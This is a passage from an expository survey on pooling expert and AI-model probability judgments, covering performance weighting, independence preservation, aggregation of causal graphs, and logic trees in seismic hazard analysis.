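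The main evidence on test-based weights comes from Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They reanalysed 33 expert panels, each with 4 to 21 members and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They set performance weights using about 80% of the questions, then scored the resulting pools on the rest by multiplying statistical accuracy by informativeness. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. The gain came entirely from informativeness. The performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools but only about 75% as statistically accurate.

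The newest comparisons use AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, took forecasts by 70 language models from ForecastBench, a running test on real events. They sorted the models into 16 groups that had answered the same questions, and pooled pairs of models within each group, leaving out the group's most accurate one. That gave 1,121 pairs:

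| Pool of two models | Did at least as well as both members | Did at least as well as the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 95.7% | 28.1% |
| Logarithmic, learned weights | 91.2% | 7.5% |
| Linear, equal weights | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 61.5% | 4.6% |

An equal-weight linear pool can't do worse than the average of its two members, but the third row shows that it did worse than the better one in about a third of the pairs. To test learned weights, Peng and colleagues fitted each pool on about half of its group's questions and scored it on the rest. Learning the weights made both rules much more likely to match their better member, but only the linear pool gained much against the group's best model. Part of the linear pool's gain may come from rescaling, since the learned weights didn't have to sum to one and could correct models that were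 consistently too high or too low. The last column is a harsh test because the researchers identified each group's best model with hindsight.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which models are worth adding to a pool in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They had five models answer 113 questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, then scored every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant answer of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 each. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its answers differed more from the others'. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but the pattern fits the averaging identity and supports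 the suspicion that ten more hydrologists from camp B would add very little.

Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two forecasts, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the multiplied odds all fall on the same side of one half. For forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, the three rules give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63. A study that pooled pairs of forecasts and counted only correct yes-or-no calls would score all three rules equally, so it couldn't show which one gives better probabilities.

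### What the records leave out

All these studies use questions with known answers, mostly about events that resolved within about a year. Expert panels usually exist because the quantity of interest can't be observed soon. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a true test on that quantity is therefore seldom possible, and their scores come from the calibration questions instead.

Pooling also works best on a long list of varied questions. If one forecaster is too high on an election and too low on an oil price, and another has the opposite errors, averaging cancels some of both. In a dispute between models, the errors all go the same way. If camp A's river model is wrong, it is wrong about every river of that type, and a pooled estimate of 4 metres will be about two metres out on all of them, so a hundred such rivers are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

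The records are good evidence that a pool will usually beat a forecaster picked at random, and that unequal weights are worth using where there is data to set them, but they are little help in deciding how much weight to give a theory of ice cliffs.

### One choice or many

For a single decision by expected value, the split between camps makes no difference. Suppose a choice costs L if the event happens and M if it doesn't. Averaging its expected cost over the camps gives

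Σ wᵢ[pᵢL + (1 − pᵢ)M] = p̄L + (1 − p̄)M

The decision depends only on p̄, which must be the arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. A town deciding once and for all whether to build a wall should therefore make the same choice whether its experts are split evenly between 0 and 1 or all answer 0.5.

That changes when several events depend on the same dispute. Imagine ten levees of one design. Camp A gives each a 1% chance of failing this decade and camp B gives each 19%, so the equal-weight pool is 10%. On a second panel, every expert gives each levee 10%. Everyone on both panels thinks the levees fail independently of one another.

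| | Unanimous panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 35% | 51% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 7% | 15% |
| Chance that a second levee fails, once one has | 10% | 18% |

An emergency planner with repair crews for two levees is twice as likely to run short under the split panel. The last row again reflects the updating of weights. One failure raises camp B's weight from 50% to 95%, so the planner should start inspecting the other nine levees, whereas under the unanimous panel one failure gives no reason to expect more. Someone given only the pooled 10% would calculate the first column for both panels.

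The split also determines how much research is worth. Suppose the wall costs $4 million and a flood above 4 metres would do $10 million of damage without it. At a probability of 50%, the expected damage is $5 million, so the town builds the wall whichever panel it consulted. Suppose also that a study could establish which river model is right. If the camps are split, there is an even chance that the study will show that camp A is right and the town can safely skip the wall. The study therefore reduces the town's expected cost from $4 million to about $2 million, and is worth buying for up to the $2 million saved. If the hydrologists all answered 50% because nobody can forecast the weather that determines the flood, the town would build the wall whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing to it.

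## Does pooling keep what experts agree on about causes?

An aid agency that hopes to prevent a famine needs to know what causes famines as well as how likely one is. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an agency that consults three experts about one region. All three think that rainfall is the main influence on crop yields and that poor crops can lead to famine, but they disagree about political conflict:

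| | Does conflict reduce crop yields? | Does conflict cause famine in other ways? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | No | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No |
| Expert 3 | Yes | Yes, by disrupting food distribution |

An analyst can draw each opinion as a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, because no variable in such a graph can be its own cause.

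A causal graph also implies that some facts are irrelevant to others. In expert 2's graph, conflict affects famine only through crops. Once the agency knows the crop yield, learning about conflict doesn't help it predict famine, so conflict and famine are independent given the yield. If two variables share no cause and neither affects the other, they are unconditionally independent.

When every expert agrees that two events are independent, it seems natural to want them to be independent in the pooled distribution too. Statisticians call this requirement independence preservation. The linear and logarithmic pools both fail it, though in different circumstances.

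### How averaging links unrelated events

Suppose two experts agree that famine in the region comes from a combination of drought and political instability, and that these two causes have nothing to do with each other. The pessimist gives each of them a probability of 0.8, and the optimist gives each 0.2. An equal-weight linear pool then gives:

| | Drought | Instability | Both | Drought × instability |
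|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Optimist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

If drought and instability are independent, the last two columns match. They match for each expert but not for the pool, which gives instability a 68% probability if there is a drought and 32% if there isn't.

To see when this happens, let d₁ and d₂ be the experts' probabilities for drought and i₁ and i₂ their probabilities for instability. Each expert's probability for both events is d × i, so the gap between the pool's last two columns is

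(d₁i₁ + d₂i₂)/2 − (d₁ + d₂)/2 × (i₁ + i₂)/2 = (d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂)/4

Here the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.09. It is zero only if the experts agree on the probability of drought or on the probability of instability. Unequal weights don't remove it. With weights w and 1 − w, the factor of one quarter becomes w(1 − w), which is zero only when one expert has all the weight.

The gap can also be negative. If one expert expects drought but not instability and the other expects the reverse, the pool assigns a probability of only 0.16 to both events happening together, as if a drought made the region more stable. On a larger panel, the gap is the covariance across experts between their estimates for the two events, so it can happen to be zero.

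In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (1999) trace the observation to Yule in 1903. The effect is small when the experts give similar probabilities for either event. In Pennock and Wellman's example, one expert gives the two events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.8 and 0.6. The pooled probability that both events occur is 0.365, while the product of their individual pooled probabilities is 0.3575.

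### What the logarithmic pool keeps

The logarithmic pool keeps drought and instability independent, as they are for both the pessimist and the optimist. The geometric mean of the two experts' probabilities is 0.16 for each of the four combinations of drought and instability, so each has a probability of 0.25 after rescaling. When a model contains only two events, this pool always keeps them independent if the experts do.

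The trouble starts when the model also includes an effect that the two events share. Suppose both experts now agree that drought and instability are independent, with a probability of 0.5 each, and that famine is impossible unless both occur. They disagree only about what happens then. One expert gives famine a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The logarithmic pool of the whole distribution is:

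| Outcome | One expert | The other | Geometric mean | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause, no famine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| Drought only, no famine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| Instability only, no famine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| Both causes, famine | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| Both causes, no famine | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

Adding the rows with a drought gives a drought probability of 0.44, although both experts said 0.5. The two causes are also no longer independent, since the probability of instability is now 0.375 if there is a drought and 0.5 if there isn't.

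This happens because a geometric mean is lower when the experts disagree. They disagree about famine only when both causes are present, so that combination loses probability to the others. If the agency had never asked about famine, the geometric pool would have left the probability of drought at 0.5. The linear pool leaves the probabilities of both causes unchanged because the experts agree on them.

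Pennock and Wellman prove that the logarithmic pool always preserves one type of shared independence. Take one event and divide all the others in the model, leaving none out, into two groups. If every expert thinks the second group is irrelevant to the event once the first is known, the same holds in the pool. For example, suppose the model contains only rain, crop yield and famine, and every expert thinks rain affects famine only through crop yield. Then in the pool, too, rain is irrelevant to famine once the crop yield is known.

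Drought and instability don't meet the condition, because they are independent only when famine is left out. Once an observer knows whether there was a famine, each cause becomes evidence about the other. If there was a drought but no famine, for instance, instability is less likely than before.

A graph without arrows, called a Markov network, can show the same result. It links two events unless they are independent given all the others. To turn a causal graph into a Markov network, an analyst links any two causes that share an effect and removes the arrowheads. The logarithmic pool fits any Markov network that the experts share, and if their networks differ, it fits the network containing all their links. In the famine example, the conversion links drought to instability, and the pool creates this dependence.

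### Is the new correlation a fault?

Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, considered rules under which the pooled probability of each outcome depends, apart from rescaling, only on the probabilities the experts give to that outcome. The linear and logarithmic pools both work this way. With five or more possible outcomes, the only such rules that preserve every independence the experts share are those that copy a single expert. Genest and Wagner concluded that it is unreasonable to require a rule to preserve every shared independence, although people have often recommended doing so, as Wagner (2011) notes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*.

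The requirement is hard to meet partly because it covers events nobody cares about, such as "drought without a price rise" and "either a price rise or an election without a strike". Pennock and Wellman therefore tried a weaker version that protects independence only between the events the model names. This version allows one more rule, which ignores the experts and gives every outcome the same probability. The impossibility returns if the pool must also reproduce the experts' opinion when they all agree.

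Bradley and colleagues draw a different lesson from the theorem. They think a pool should preserve an independence when the experts agree on the causal reason for it, and they look for another method that does so. They don't defend independences that experts accept for different causal reasons. For example, experts might all say that X and Y are independent given Z when some think X causes Y through Z, some think Y causes X through Z, and others see no connection among the three.

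One can also defend the correlation as uncertainty about which expert is right. Suppose the agency thinks the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right, and then a drought comes. The pessimist gave drought a probability four times as high as the optimist did, so Bayes' rule raises the pessimist's weight from 50% to 80%. The agency should now give instability a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, the same as in the linear pool. The probability rises because the drought makes the pessimist, who also predicted instability, more credible, even though the drought doesn't cause instability.

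This defence assumes that each expert is right about both events or about neither. If being right about the weather is unrelated to being right about politics, there are four equally likely cases instead of two. The probabilities that both events occur are then 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which average to 0.25, and the correlation disappears. The linear pool's 0.34 therefore makes more sense if one thing explains both of the pessimist's high figures, such as a belief that official records understate past crises of every kind, than if the pessimist reached them separately. Analysts who multiply pooled probabilities to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe face the same question of whether an expert's figures share an explanation.

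Even where the correlation is justified, it is a poor guide to action. The linear pool gives drought a probability of 68% in an unstable region and 32% in a stable one. An analyst who read this as cause and effect would conclude that peacekeepers can prevent droughts, which both experts would call absurd. To predict what peacekeepers would achieve, the agency should calculate their effect in each expert's model and then average the results. Peacekeepers leave the chance of drought at 80% in one model and 20% in the other, so the average stays at 50%. The pooled distribution alone isn't enough for this calculation, because it doesn't show which correlations come from causes and which come from doubt about which expert is right. Keeping the two experts' distributions as a set, without averaging them, would avoid the confusion, since drought and instability are independent in each.

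So Bradley and colleagues are right about interventions, but when the experts represent rival camps, the defenders of the linear pool are right about forecasts. An agency that can cope with a drought or a political crisis, but not both, should want to know that the chance of both is 34%, not 25%.

### Graphs first, numbers second

Bradley and colleagues recommend pooling in two stages. The panel first settles on a causal graph, and the analyst then pools the numbers in a way that fits it. For any causal graph, the probability of a full set of outcomes is a product with one factor for each variable:

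P(all the outcomes) = P(v₁ | its direct causes) × P(v₂ | its direct causes) × … × P(vₘ | its direct causes)

The analyst pools each factor separately, using a linear or logarithmic pool, and then multiplies the pooled factors. In the pessimist and optimist example, the graph has no arrow between drought and instability, and each has a pooled probability of 0.5, so the chance of both is 0.25. In the shared effect example, drought and instability stay at 0.5, the chance of famine given both is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, and the overall chance of famine is 0.125. Neither example now has a correlation that the experts deny.

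The method also lets the analyst weight each expert differently by subject, giving the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict. A linear pool of whole distributions does not allow this.

The experts' task is easier too. With four yes-or-no variables, a full distribution requires 15 probabilities from each expert, including awkward ones such as the chance of high rainfall with poor crops, little conflict and a famine. Bradley and colleagues give an example of a graph in which rain affects crops, crops affect conflict, and crops and conflict both affect famine. This graph requires only nine probabilities, all of them simpler.

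When experts' beliefs are pooled factor by factor, the result can depend on the order in which those beliefs are stated, as Pennock and Wellman illustrate with two linked events, A and B. One expert gives A a probability of 0.2, and gives B 0.4 if A happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other gives A 0.8, and gives B 0.8 if A happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Averaging these figures gives A a probability of 0.5 and gives B 0.6 if A happens, so the chance of both is 0.30. But the experts could have expressed the same beliefs by stating the probability of B and then the probability of A given B. Averaging those figures makes the chance of both 0.33. A linear pool of the full distributions makes it 0.36.

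Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule that pools factor by factor, not just averaging, can give different answers for different orders, unless it follows a single expert or fails to reproduce a unanimous opinion. This is less worrying for causal graphs, because the causes determine the order. It matters more if the panel chose the direction of an arrow by a narrow vote.

Experts who lost such a vote present another difficulty. Suppose the agreed graph has an arrow from crops to conflict, but one expert thinks that conflict damages crops and not the other way round. Asked how likely conflict is if crops are poor, this expert could be answering any of three questions:

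- How likely is conflict if the agency learns that crops are poor? The answer is high, because poor crops are a sign of conflict.
- How likely is conflict if something else, such as a plant disease, ruins the crops? The answer is no higher than usual.
- How likely would conflict be if the group's graph were correct? The expert has to reason from a theory they reject, and Bradley and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to derive the answer from the expert's own model.

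### Voting on arrows

A simple way to settle the graph is to vote on each arrow. With the three experts from the start of this section, a majority accepts both disputed arrows, and the result is expert 3's graph. But a majority vote can also fail, as another panel from Bradley and colleagues shows. These experts agree about rainfall and disagree about everything else:

| | Opinion | Crops → famine | Famine → conflict | Conflict → crops |
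|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Poor crops cause famine, which causes conflict | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert B | Famine causes conflict, which damages crops | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert C | Conflict damages crops, which causes famine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each expert's opinion is coherent, but the causal links that most experts accept form a loop, in which poor crops cause famine, famine causes conflict, and conflict causes poor crops. No expert accepts all three links, and an acyclic causal graph can't represent them together.

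Bradley and colleagues prove that a better voting rule won't remove the difficulty. If there are at least three variables, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts any combination of loop-free graphs from the experts.
- **Acyclicity.** The resulting graph never contains a loop.
- **Unbiasedness.** Whether the result includes an arrow depends only on what the experts think of that arrow, and the rule doesn't favour including arrows over leaving them out.
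- **Non-dictatorship.** The result isn't always the graph of one particular expert.

The theorem is related to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, where majority preferences can also form a cycle. A panel therefore has to give up one of the conditions.

Giving up universal domain does no harm if the experts happen to agree on enough. If they agree on the order in which things happen, and that causes come before their effects, no vote can produce a loop. Majority voting also avoids loops if the experts can be arranged in a line so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then always adopts the middle expert's graph. The three original experts can be arranged this way, with expert 3 in the middle. Bradley and colleagues don't recommend giving up acyclicity, since nearly everyone who works on causation accepts it.

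A panel can give up part of unbiasedness by requiring more than a simple majority for each arrow. With m variables, loops are impossible if every arrow needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts. With four variables, that means more than three quarters. A loop would have at most four arrows, each rejected by fewer than a quarter of the experts, so at least one expert would have rejected none of them. That expert would accept the entire loop, which no expert does. The required support rises quickly with the number of variables, and with ten it is more than 90%.

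The rule can also consider the arrows together instead of one at a time. The panel might vote on them in sequence and exclude any arrow that would complete a loop. If experts A, B and C vote first on crops to famine and then on famine to conflict, both pass, the last arrow is excluded, and expert A's graph wins. Voting first on a different pair of arrows makes another expert's graph win, so whoever sets the voting order can choose the result. Alternatively, the panel could adopt the loop-free graph that differs from the experts' graphs by the fewest arrows in total. Here the three experts' own graphs tie, each differing from the other two by a total of four arrows.

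Finally, the panel could let one trusted expert decide the graph and still pool everyone's numbers.

Demanding strong support for each arrow creates a problem at the second stage. Leaving out an arrow forces the pool to treat variables as independent, even if most experts think they are connected. If no arrow gets enough support, the pool makes every variable independent of every other.

A panel can reach a similar result even when it agrees that one thing causes another. Suppose three experts are sure that conflict leads to famine, but one thinks it does so by damaging crops, one by blocking roads and one by driving traders away. Each arrow has only one supporter out of three, so even majority rule rejects them all. The pooled graph then shows no connection between conflict and famine, although every expert believes there is one. Bradley and colleagues raise this kind of case as a reason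 to consider arrows together, but they don't offer a rule that handles it.

### Combining models that fit together

Sometimes experts' graphs differ only because one is more detailed. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) gives a rule for merging models in such cases. Its models contain equations as well as arrows, so each model specifies what value a variable takes once its causes are fixed.

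Two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, one of them gives an account of its causes that is at least as detailed as the other's and consistent with it. This requires three things:

- The direct causes in the simpler account are the nearest shared variables that lead to the variable in the detailed one.
- Influences from outside the detailed model reach the variable only through those causes.
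- If somebody sets all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, the variable also takes the same value in both.

The merged model takes each variable's equation from the more detailed account. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the result has no loops and that whatever was true in either model stays true in the merged one. Merging also makes it possible to answer questions that neither expert could answer alone, such as what happens if a government changes both something only the first expert considered and something only the second did.

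In an example about domestic violence, one expert thinks that violence affects whether the victim calls the police, which affects whether the police make an arrest. Another links violence directly to arrest and thinks that arrest affects later violence through formal punishment and the disapproval of people the offender knows. If the equations agree, the merged model puts the call between the violence and the arrest and keeps the second expert's account of how arrest affects later violence. The criminologists who first discussed these models had already merged them this way, without a formal rule.

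The famine models are incompatible. If one expert thinks conflict affects famine directly and another thinks it acts only through crops, neither model is a more detailed version of the other. In that case, the rule assigns probabilities to the models and to every merger of compatible ones, based on how much the policymaker trusts each expert, rather than searching for a compromise.

Suppose the policymaker gives a 40% chance of being right to the expert who says conflict acts only through crops, and 60% to one who says it acts directly. A further expert, trusted at 50%, agrees with the direct account and adds that government corruption causes conflict. The calculation treats the experts' chances of being right as independent, discards the combinations in which incompatible experts are both right or nobody is, and rescales the rest:

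| Who is right | Before rescaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the "through crops" expert | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only the "direct" expert | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only the "corruption" expert | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Both the "direct" and "corruption" experts | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

To decide whether a measure would prevent famine, the policymaker adds up the probabilities of the models in which it works. This linear pool of whole causal models keeps each one intact, so it doesn't create a causal graph that no expert holds.

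Its weak point is that it assumes the experts' chances of being right are independent. The "through crops" expert started with a 40% chance and ended with 14%, largely because the other two agree with each other. If the organiser adds another expert who holds the corruption model and has a 50% chance of being right, the figure falls to 7%. That would be too low if the newcomer merely learned the model from a colleague. Discarding the case where nobody is right also assumes that one of the listed models is correct.

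Incompatible models may still have compatible parts. Alrajeh and colleagues describe two accounts of how inmates become radicalised, one for a Pennsylvania prison and one for prisons in Texas. Both accounts include a breakdown of order, weak boundaries between inmates and radical groups outside, and missionary leaders within the prison as factors. They differ on what causes the breakdown of order but are compatible on the boundaries. A policymaker can merge the parts about boundaries and conclude that restricting inmates' street clothing or how religious leaders hold services could reduce radicalisation in both models.

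The rule avoids the impossibility theorem because it isn't neutral between including and omitting an arrow. When two compatible models contain the same variables, the merged model has an arrow only if both do. Alrajeh and colleagues think neutrality is an unreasonable requirement. They say their rule meets the other conditions, but a rule that doesn't merge incompatible graphs arguably violates universal domain too.

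### Did the expert reject the cause or never consider it?

A missing arrow in an expert's causal diagram can mean that the expert considered a cause and rejected it, or never thought about it. A vote on arrows counts both as a "no". Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) separate the two cases in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* by recording which possible causes each expert considered.

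In their example, a scientist wants to know when a chemical reaction will occur. One expert studies the reaction and knows that it needs more of the ingredients when it is cold. Another studies how one ingredient is made and knows that freezing temperatures increase the amount produced. Each ignores the effect of temperature that the other studies. Their equations conflict, so the models would be incompatible under the rule of Alrajeh and colleagues.

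Friedenberg and Halpern prefer one expert's equation for a variable if that expert considered every cause the other did and can reproduce the other's results. The reaction expert can do this for the reaction, because the other expert's equation describes only what happens when the temperature is cool, neither freezing nor hot. Likewise, the ingredient expert can account for the reaction expert's simpler view of the ingredient. The combined model takes one equation from each expert and includes both effects of temperature.

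An interviewer could apply this to the famine panel by asking expert 2 about the blocked roads that expert 3 mentioned. If expert 2 had only been thinking about farming, the disagreement may disappear. But if expert 2 has studied food distribution in earlier conflicts and found no effect, the structural disagreement is real.

### Merging graphs by computer

Most recent work on merging causal graphs comes from causal discovery, in which software infers graphs from data. Different programs often infer different graphs from the same data, so researchers face much the same problem as a panel organiser.

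*Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) averages graphs from different methods or different random parts of the data. The paper proves that its averages contain no loops if every arrow has more than a 1 − 1/p share of the total weight, where p is the number of variables. Bradley and colleagues found the same threshold for experts. It may exclude fewer arrows here, because graphs inferred from the same data are more likely to agree than rival experts are. The paper also notes that a lower threshold is enough if the graphs are known to have no long loops.

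*Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) builds its graph by first deciding which variables are connected, then identifying where two causes share an effect, and finally setting the direction of the remaining connections. If adding a shared effect would create a loop, the program rejects it and restores the previous graph. This resembles voting in sequence, so the result may depend on which connections the program considers first.

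In *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) apply the two-stage method to fairness in systems that make predictions about people. The method guarantees that the pooled model is fair even if the experts' own models are unfair. Fair here means that a prediction would stay the same if the person's race, for example, had been different.

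*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) questions whether each expert should have to commit to a graph. Drawing a complete graph can hide how unsure an expert was about particular arrows. The alternative is to ask experts about pairs of variables and model how reliable each expert's answers are. This makes better use of people who know only part of the subject. Merging complete graphs works less well when experts contradict one another.

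*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) combines graphs from several programs with answers from an expert who may make mistakes. The expert can be asked whether a particular connection exists and which way it runs. A panel organiser could likewise ask the famine experts to discuss only the two arrows that start from conflict, since they already agree on the other two.

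## How do earthquake hazard studies weight rival models?

Engineers who design nuclear power plants, dams and large bridges need to know how likely the ground is to shake hard enough to damage them. They can rarely work this out from records alone. As Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini note in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* (2023), historical catalogues often cover only a few centuries, while a full test of a hazard model would need thousands of years of data. Since the 1980s, analysts have therefore combined rival models in a logic tree, a branching diagram of alternative models and parameter values with a weight on each branch.

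### What a hazard study computes

A hazard study estimates the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level, such as a peak acceleration of 0.3 g (30% of the acceleration due to gravity). It needs two kinds of model. A source model describes where earthquakes start and how often each magnitude occurs. A ground-motion model predicts how strongly an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance will shake the site. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, give the standard formula for the yearly rate of shaking above a level a:

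rate(a) = Σ over sources of ν × ∫∫ P(shaking > a | m, r) × f(m) × f(r) dm dr

Here ν is the number of earthquakes per year on one source, and f(m) and f(r) describe how often those earthquakes have magnitude m and occur at distance r. A small rate is almost equal to the yearly probability.

At a hypothetical site, only magnitude 7 earthquakes on one nearby fault could produce shaking of 0.3 g. The ground-motion model predicts a median of 0.18 g for such earthquakes, but shaking varies from one earthquake to another, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in its natural logarithm. This puts 0.3 g at 0.85 standard deviations above the median, so about 20% of these earthquakes exceed it. If one occurs every 1,000 years on average, the yearly rate of shaking above 0.3 g is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

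The scatter is aleatory uncertainty, meaning randomness in the process. Doubt about whether magnitude 7 earthquakes come every 1,000 years or every 200 is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge about the process. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish the two by imagining that seismologists had thousands of years of earthquake and shaking records for the site. Their epistemic uncertainty would almost vanish, but they still couldn't say how hard the ground would shake next year. The integral averages over aleatory uncertainty within one pair of models. The analyst deals with epistemic uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation with other models.

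The boundary between lack of knowledge and randomness depends on how the analyst builds the model, and experts can easily misunderstand it. In a safety study of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, experts put weights on five pressures at which the containment building might fail. A weight could have meant the probability that the building would always fail at that pressure, or the share of occasions on which it would. The reviewers interpreted the question differently, and the group eventually decided that the randomness was small enough to ignore.

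### Building a small logic tree

Suppose seismologists disagree about the fault near the site. One camp favours the Gutenberg–Richter law, and the other favours the characteristic earthquake model, which predicts more large earthquakes. An analyst could build the tree in four steps:

1. Give the Gutenberg–Richter model a weight of 0.6 and the characteristic model a weight of 0.4.
2. Split the Gutenberg–Richter branch into three, for b-values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The characteristic branch stays whole.
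3. Multiply the weights along each path. The path through b = 0.9, for example, gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
4. Calculate the hazard for each path, multiply it by the path's weight, and add up the results.

If the area has 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 per century, the three b-values imply a magnitude 7 earthquake every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years. Let the characteristic model put the interval at 200 years. With the same 20% chance of exceeding 0.3 g each time, the tree gives:

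| Path | Weight | Magnitude 7 earthquakes per year | Yearly rate above 0.3 g | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.000072 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.000048 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
| Characteristic | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000400 |
| Mean hazard | 1.00 | | | 0.000538 |

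The mean hazard is the weighted average of the rates on all the paths, so it is a linear pool of models. Here it is about 1 in 1,860 per year. No path gives that figure, which falls between the highest Gutenberg–Richter rate (1 in 2,500) and the characteristic rate (1 in 1,000). The characteristic model has 40% of the weight but contributes 74% of the mean, which is one reason analysts disagree over whether to report the mean or the whole spread.

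The weights at the second node are conditional on the choice at the first. As Zanetti explains, each weight represents the probability that a choice is correct if all the earlier choices were correct.

Real trees are much bigger. The tree for California's 2014 earthquake forecast, UCERF3, has seven choices with two to five options each, which makes 1,440 paths. One choice is among four models of how fast the faults are slipping.

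### Who sets the weights

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their mean hazards differed significantly at most sites, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain why. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee concluded that such differences came mainly from how studies handled their experts rather than from the earth science. Its 1997 report, by Budnitz and colleagues, is the basis for most later guidance.

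The committee separated roles that earlier studies had mixed. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including their own. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same scientist can be a proponent and an evaluator at different times, as long as everyone knows which role they are playing.

How many people take part depends on how important and contentious the issue is:

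| Level | How the integrator learns about the models | Who evaluates them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and draws on experience | The integrator |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and people with special knowledge of the area | The integrator |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate | The integrator |
| 4 | Organises a panel that questions the proponents | Each panel member, with the integrator combining their answers |

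A single study can use different levels for different issues. Budnitz and colleagues imagine a large suspension bridge in Illinois, where the main dispute is whether prehistoric earthquakes in the nearby Wabash Valley were large. The sponsor could pay for Level 3 workshops on that dispute and handle everything else at Level 1.

At every level, the aim is to represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if it carried out the study. This community is partly hypothetical, because "informed" assumes that everyone in the field has seen the same data and heard the same debates as the participants. On a Level 4 panel, each evaluator gives their own distribution and then estimates the community's. If most panel members place themselves below the community average, the integrator learns that the panel is unrepresentative.

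The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus:

1. Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
2. Every expert holds the same probability distribution.
3. All the experts agree that a combined distribution represents the panel.
4. All the experts agree that a combined distribution represents the wider scientific community.

SSHAC studies aim for the fourth, which the committee considered potentially the easiest to reach because it doesn't require agreement about the science. In the committee's own workshops, ground-motion experts disagreed about which model they would choose if they could use only one, but they gave very similar weights when they had to spread them over all the models.

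This procedure partly solves the problem of a pooled distribution that nobody holds. Each evaluator is supposed to reason like the undecided resident of the flood-threatened town, and an evaluator who sincerely does so believes a mixture of the models.

But the experts agree partly because the organisers choose who takes part. In the hazard study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers could remove an expert who began to advocate one model to the exclusion of all others. A seismologist who thinks the rival model has no merit would struggle to remain on such a panel. Similar weights among the remaining members are therefore weak evidence that the camps' views have converged.

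### From several evaluators to one distribution

The integrator normally gives the evaluators equal weight, provided they have seen the same evidence, are equally credible and fairly represent the field. Budnitz and colleagues explain when to use unequal weights. Suppose one of five panel members insists on a single model that hardly anyone else accepts. If the panel grew to nine, each of the other four members would probably gain a like-minded colleague and the lone expert would not, so the lone expert's weight would fall from one fifth to one ninth. The integrator can use the smaller weight without deciding who is right about the science.

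That addresses the problem of an unrepresentative panel, but not Keith's objection to counting experts. The lone expert still gets a weight of one ninth based on how many scientists agree, regardless of the evidence for the model.

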